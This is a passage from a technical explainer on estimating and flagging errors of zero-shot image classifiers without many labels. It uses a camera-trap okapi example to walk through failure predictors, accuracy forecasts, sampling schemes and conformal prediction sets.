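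Unlabelled inputs also allow signals that depend on how the new data look. Elsahar and Gallé tested three types. The first is how well a second classifier can learn to tell old texts from new ones, on the theory that accuracy drops more when the two are easy to tell apart. The second is the drop in the model's average confidence. The third is how well a new classifier, trained on the model's own labels for the new texts, performs on the old ones.

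The best signal was of the first type. It compared the texts as the sentiment model represents them internally, so that differences irrelevant to sentiment would matter less. Elsahar and Gallé then started each text with a tag showing whether it was old or new. The tag was unrelated to sentiment, but it made the signal slightly worse than predicting the mean (an error of 4.6 points against 4.35). The confidence signals were still off by less than 3 points. Camera-trap pictures often have a date or a maker's logo in one corner, which could mislead the first type of signal in the same way.

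### Ranking without labels

A user may only need to know where a classifier does worst. Rammouz, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?*, tested whether a second model can help rank domains by a classifier's performance. They trained or prompted a classifier on one domain and gave the second model examples of the classifier's right and wrong answers. The second model then predicted which of the classifier's answers in the other domains were wrong, and they ranked the domains by the number of predicted errors.

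The two collections were tweets from 15 American cities, to be classified as offensive or not, and Amazon reviews from 15 product categories. Gemma-3-12B was the best second model for the tweets, with an average rank correlation of 0.635 between predicted and real accuracy, but its correlation on the reviews was -0.015. The best second model for the reviews was LLaMa-3.1-8B, with 0.392.

Rammouz and colleagues identify two conditions for trusting such a ranking. The first is that real accuracies differ enough between domains. Their standard deviation was 2.8 points for the cities and only 1.5 for the products, so small errors could reorder the products. When the researchers artificially widened the differences, the correlation rose from roughly 0.2 to 0.8. The second is that the predicted errors match the classifier's real ones. A user can check this on labelled domains but has to assume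 it also holds for the new one.

The first condition is easier to meet for unseen categories, because their accuracies often differ by tens of percentage points. But the project doesn't know which photographs show okapis, as it would know which city a tweet came from, so it can group photographs only by the label the classifier gave them. The predicted errors among photographs labelled "okapi" then estimate how many of those labels are wrong, but they don't include okapis that the classifier labelled "zebra".

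### Flagging attributes that a photograph obscures

*Predicting Failures of Vision Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2014) proposed a warning system called ALERT. It is a classifier that learns from examples of another system's successes and failures to predict which individual inputs that system is likely to get wrong.

For zero-shot classification, each attribute detector has its own ALERT model. Training and testing use three separate groups of categories: one to train the attribute detectors, one to train ALERT on the detectors' mistakes, and one to test the result. ALERT therefore learns from mistakes on categories that were new to the detectors, which are the kind it needs to predict. A wrong answer counts as a mistake only if the detector's probability is below 0.25 or above 0.75. Each ALERT model receives only the outputs of all the attribute detectors.

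When ALERT flags an attribute, the classifier leaves it out of the product for that image. For the okapi photographed at dusk, the detectors for stripes, hooves and black-and-white returned 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, and the classifier chose zebra using all three. If ALERT flags the black-and-white detector, zebra and okapi tie at 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. The classifier still does not recognise the okapi, but it no longer gives a confident wrong answer, and a person can look at the picture.

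On average, ALERT dropped 12 of 85 attributes per image for animals, 12 of 73 for faces, 32 of 102 for scenes and 7 of 64 for objects. Zero-shot accuracy was higher on all four collections than with every attribute included. It was also higher than with two other ways of dropping the same number of attributes. The first, dropping the detectors with outputs nearest 0.5, did little because such outputs hardly affect the product. The second, dropping the least accurate detectors for all images, helped consistently only on the animals. A detector's reliability evidently depends on the photograph as well as the attribute.

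Zhang and colleagues also suggest a way to decide when a system should decline to answer. A right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses *C* points and no answer earns nothing. If the probability of being right is *p*, answering pays when

$$p>\frac{C}{1+C}$$

With their value of *C* = 0.5, the system should answer whenever *p* is above one third. If a false okapi sighting harms the project nine times as much as a true one helps it, *p* has to be above 90%.

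### Flagging errors of vision-language models

*ViLU* (Lafon, Karmim and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar warning system for CLIP-type models. A small network takes vectors for the image, the name the model chose, and an average of all the names on the list, weighted by their relevance to the image. It outputs the probability that the chosen name is wrong. The third vector lets the network account for rival names, so it can give "husky" a higher probability of error when "Eskimo dog" is also on the list.

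The simplest alternative is to flag images whose highest softmax probability is low. Lafon and colleagues compare the two by the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%. With errors as the positives, this is the share of correct answers that a user has to flag to catch 95% of the errors, so lower is better.

| What ViLU trained on | Highest probability | ViLU |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled images of the test categories, 13 datasets | 70.6% | 29.9% |
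| 12 million web images with captions, 12 datasets | 70.5% | 68.6% |

The large gain in the first row requires labelled images of the categories in use, which a zero-shot user does not have. The advantage almost disappears in the second row, which is closer to the zero-shot case. ViLU did better than the simple rule on eight of the twelve datasets and worse on four, including cars (84.1% against 73.4%), although the paper's text describes it as better on all twelve.

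The 12 million web captions used for training mention many of the test categories, so even the second row does not test ViLU on categories absent from training. Coverage seems to matter, since the average fell to 63.1% when Lafon and colleagues trained ViLU on captions made from the training labels of the same twelve datasets. They provide no evidence that ViLU beats the simple rule for rare species, which few captions mention.

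*FailSAE* (2026) trains a newer failure predictor for CLIP models that also sorts errors into three types, depending on whether the image is ordinary, unlike the usual data, or deliberately altered to mislead the model. A user tests any of these predictors the same way as ALERT, by training it on some seen categories and counting the errors it catches on other seen categories.

### One labelled image per category

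Vorster, Maniparambil and colleagues (2026), in *Underrepresented in Foundation Model Pretraining Data?*, forecast a CLIP model's average accuracy on a dataset from one labelled photograph of each category. For each photograph, a language model writes one caption that fits and five captions for other categories that look similar. The researchers measure how similar the photograph is to each of these six captions and to six plain prompts. Each prompt is "a photo of" plus a category name, which is right in one prompt and wrong in the other five. Ridge regression, a form of linear regression that keeps the weights small, turns the twelve similarities into a forecast.

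They fitted the regression on eleven datasets and tested it on five others. The correlation between forecast and real accuracy was 0.96. The table shows the figures behind this correlation. Its last column gives the typical error (one standard error) of a simpler method, counting how many of the same photographs the model labels correctly.

| Dataset | Categories | Real accuracy | Forecast | Error of forecast | Typical error of counting |
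|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| African food | 6 | 38% | 41% | 3 | 20 |
| Bean diseases | 3 | 40% | 26% | 14 | 28 |
| Caltech-101 | 101 | 89% | 85% | 4 | 3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 92% | 76% | 15 | 9 |
| Food-101 | 101 | 84% | 74% | 9 | 4 |

Two datasets are near 40% and three are between 84% and 92%. Just sorting them correctly into "hard" and "easy" would give a correlation of 0.99, so the forecasts' correlation of 0.96 does not show much precision. The forecasts were off by 9 percentage points on average.

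The probe looks most useful when there are few categories, because a handful of labels gives little information by itself. With a hundred categories, one image of each makes a hundred labelled images, and counting how many the classifier gets right is probably more accurate than using the probe. Vorster and colleagues forecast only the average accuracy for a dataset, so their results do not show which categories will fail.

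### How far a few labels go

If a classifier is right on a share *p* of a category's inputs, the 95% range for an estimate from *n* randomly chosen labelled examples is about

$$\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

| Labelled examples | Range at 60% accuracy |
|---|---|
| 20 | ±21 points |
| 100 | ±10 points |
| 400 | ±5 points |

Halving the range of uncertainty around an accuracy estimate takes four times as many labels. Twenty labels cannot distinguish an accuracy of 50% from one of 70%, but they can reveal a category that the classifier gets almost entirely wrong. If the real accuracy were 60%, the chance of five or fewer correct answers in twenty would be about 0.2%.

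The labels do not have to replace the forecast, because beta distributions make the two easy to combine. The forecast for the okapi was 49% with a standard deviation of about 18 points. A beta distribution with α = 3.3 and β = 3.4 has the same mean and spread. To update it, the project adds the number of correct answers to α and the number of wrong ones to β. If the classifier gets 8 of 20 okapis right, the new mean is

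$$\frac{3.3+8}{3.3+3.4+20}=42\%$$

The sum of α and β gives the forecast's weight in labelled examples. Here it is 6.7, so the forecast counts for about as much as seven labelled photographs of okapis. That justifies the work on signals if okapi photographs are impossible to get, but not if a ranger could label seven in a minute. However, the forecast covers every unseen category at once and helps to decide which ones to label.

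### Where to spend the first labels

A random sample gives a fair estimate of overall accuracy but contains few rare animals. If 3% of 10,000 photographs show okapis, a random sample of 200 will include about six. Labelling only the photographs that the classifier identifies as okapis finds more, but it shows only how many of those predictions are right, not how many okapis the classifier missed.

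The project can instead divide the photographs into groups by the classifier's answers and take a random sample from each. The forecast's list of pairs suggests the groups. In this invented example, the project spends half of its 200 labels on the okapi and its likeliest confusion, and the other half on everything else:

| Classifier's answer | Photographs | Labelled | Answers that were right | Okapis found |
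|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Okapi" | 300 | 50 | 30 | 30 |
| "Zebra", with "okapi" a close second | 500 | 50 | 35 | 12 |
| Anything else | 9,200 | 100 | 95 | 0 |

Of the 200 answers, 160 (80%) were right. This is far too low an estimate of overall accuracy because the project deliberately sampled difficult photographs. Weighting each group's accuracy by its size gives (300 × 0.60 + 500 × 0.70 + 9,200 × 0.95) / 10,000 = 92.7%. The random sample from the large group makes this estimate possible.

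The same table gives an estimate of the accuracy on okapis. The first group should contain 180 okapis and the second 120, so the classifier labels 180 of 300 correctly, or 60%. But finding no okapis in 100 photographs from the last group is still consistent with okapis making up as much as about 3% of that group, which would be 276 more. In that case, the classifier would label only 31% of okapis correctly. If the accuracy on okapis matters most, the next photographs to be labelled should come from the last group, starting with night pictures or any others in which an okapi would be hard to recognise.

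If the classifier or its prompts change after the labelling, the labels remain useful, but the groups no longer match the classifier's answers. The project team should record each photograph's chance of selection so that they can still weight the results correctly.

### Lists with a promised coverage rate

Conformal prediction is the standard way to make prediction sets, the lists of names that should include the right one, say, 90% of the time. In its simplest form, it takes *n* labelled calibration images and gives each a score of 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the right name. It sorts the scores from lowest to highest, and uses as a cut-off the score in position

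$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

where α is now the permitted error rate and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 images and α = 0.1, that is the 90th score. If it is 0.93, the list for a new image includes every name with a probability of at least 0.07.

The method works with any classifier, however poor, because a poor one produces longer lists. But *Conformal Prediction for Zero-Shot Models* stresses that the calibration images must be exchangeable with the new ones, meaning that the order in which they arrive carries no information. A project that calibrates on zebras and tigers breaks this condition when it moves on to okapis. If the model gives "okapi" a probability of at least 0.07 on only half of the okapi photographs, the lists will include the right name for only half of them, whatever rate the calibration was meant to guarantee. The calibration images must therefore come from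 the categories in use, in about the same proportions.

Even then, the guarantee holds only on average over all inputs. In *Localized Conformal Prediction for Image Classification with Vision-Language Models*, Fuchs, Bary and Macq (2026) calibrated CLIP models on 1,000 labelled images from each of nine datasets, with a target of 90%. The table gives some of their results for one model. "Simple" is the method just described. "Cumulative" scores an image by adding up the probabilities from the most likely name down to the right one.

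| Dataset | Accuracy | Simple: names per list | Simple: coverage of worst category | Cumulative: names per list | Cumulative: coverage of worst category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 89% | 1.1 | 11% | 1.6 | 90% |
| Food | 86% | 1.2 | 44% | 2.3 | 72% |
| Satellite images | 48% | 4.2 | 74% | 4.6 | 82% |
| Flowers | 71% | 5.5 | 0% | 6.4 | 0% |
| Aircraft | 25% | 18.1 | 0% | 18.5 | 0% |

On flowers and aircraft, the lists for images of at least one category almost never included that category. On pets, a different score raised coverage of the worst category from 11% to 90% while adding an average of only half a name per list, so it is worth trying more than one score. Fuchs and colleagues also gave more weight to calibration images that resemble the new image. This shortened many lists but hardly changed how much coverage varied between categories.

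A 90% guarantee for okapis requires calibrating on okapis alone. The formula then requires at least nine labelled okapi photographs, because with eight the cut-off would be the ninth-lowest of eight scores, which doesn't exist. With exactly nine, the cut-off is the highest score, so a single odd photograph can make every list very long.

The labelled images used to set the cut-off also cannot be the ones used to tune the classifier. *Conformal Prediction for Zero-Shot Models* explains that tuning makes the scores on those images unusually good, so a cut-off based on them makes the lists for new images too short. A team with 40 labelled okapi images has to divide them between the two tasks if it wants both better prompts and reliable lists.
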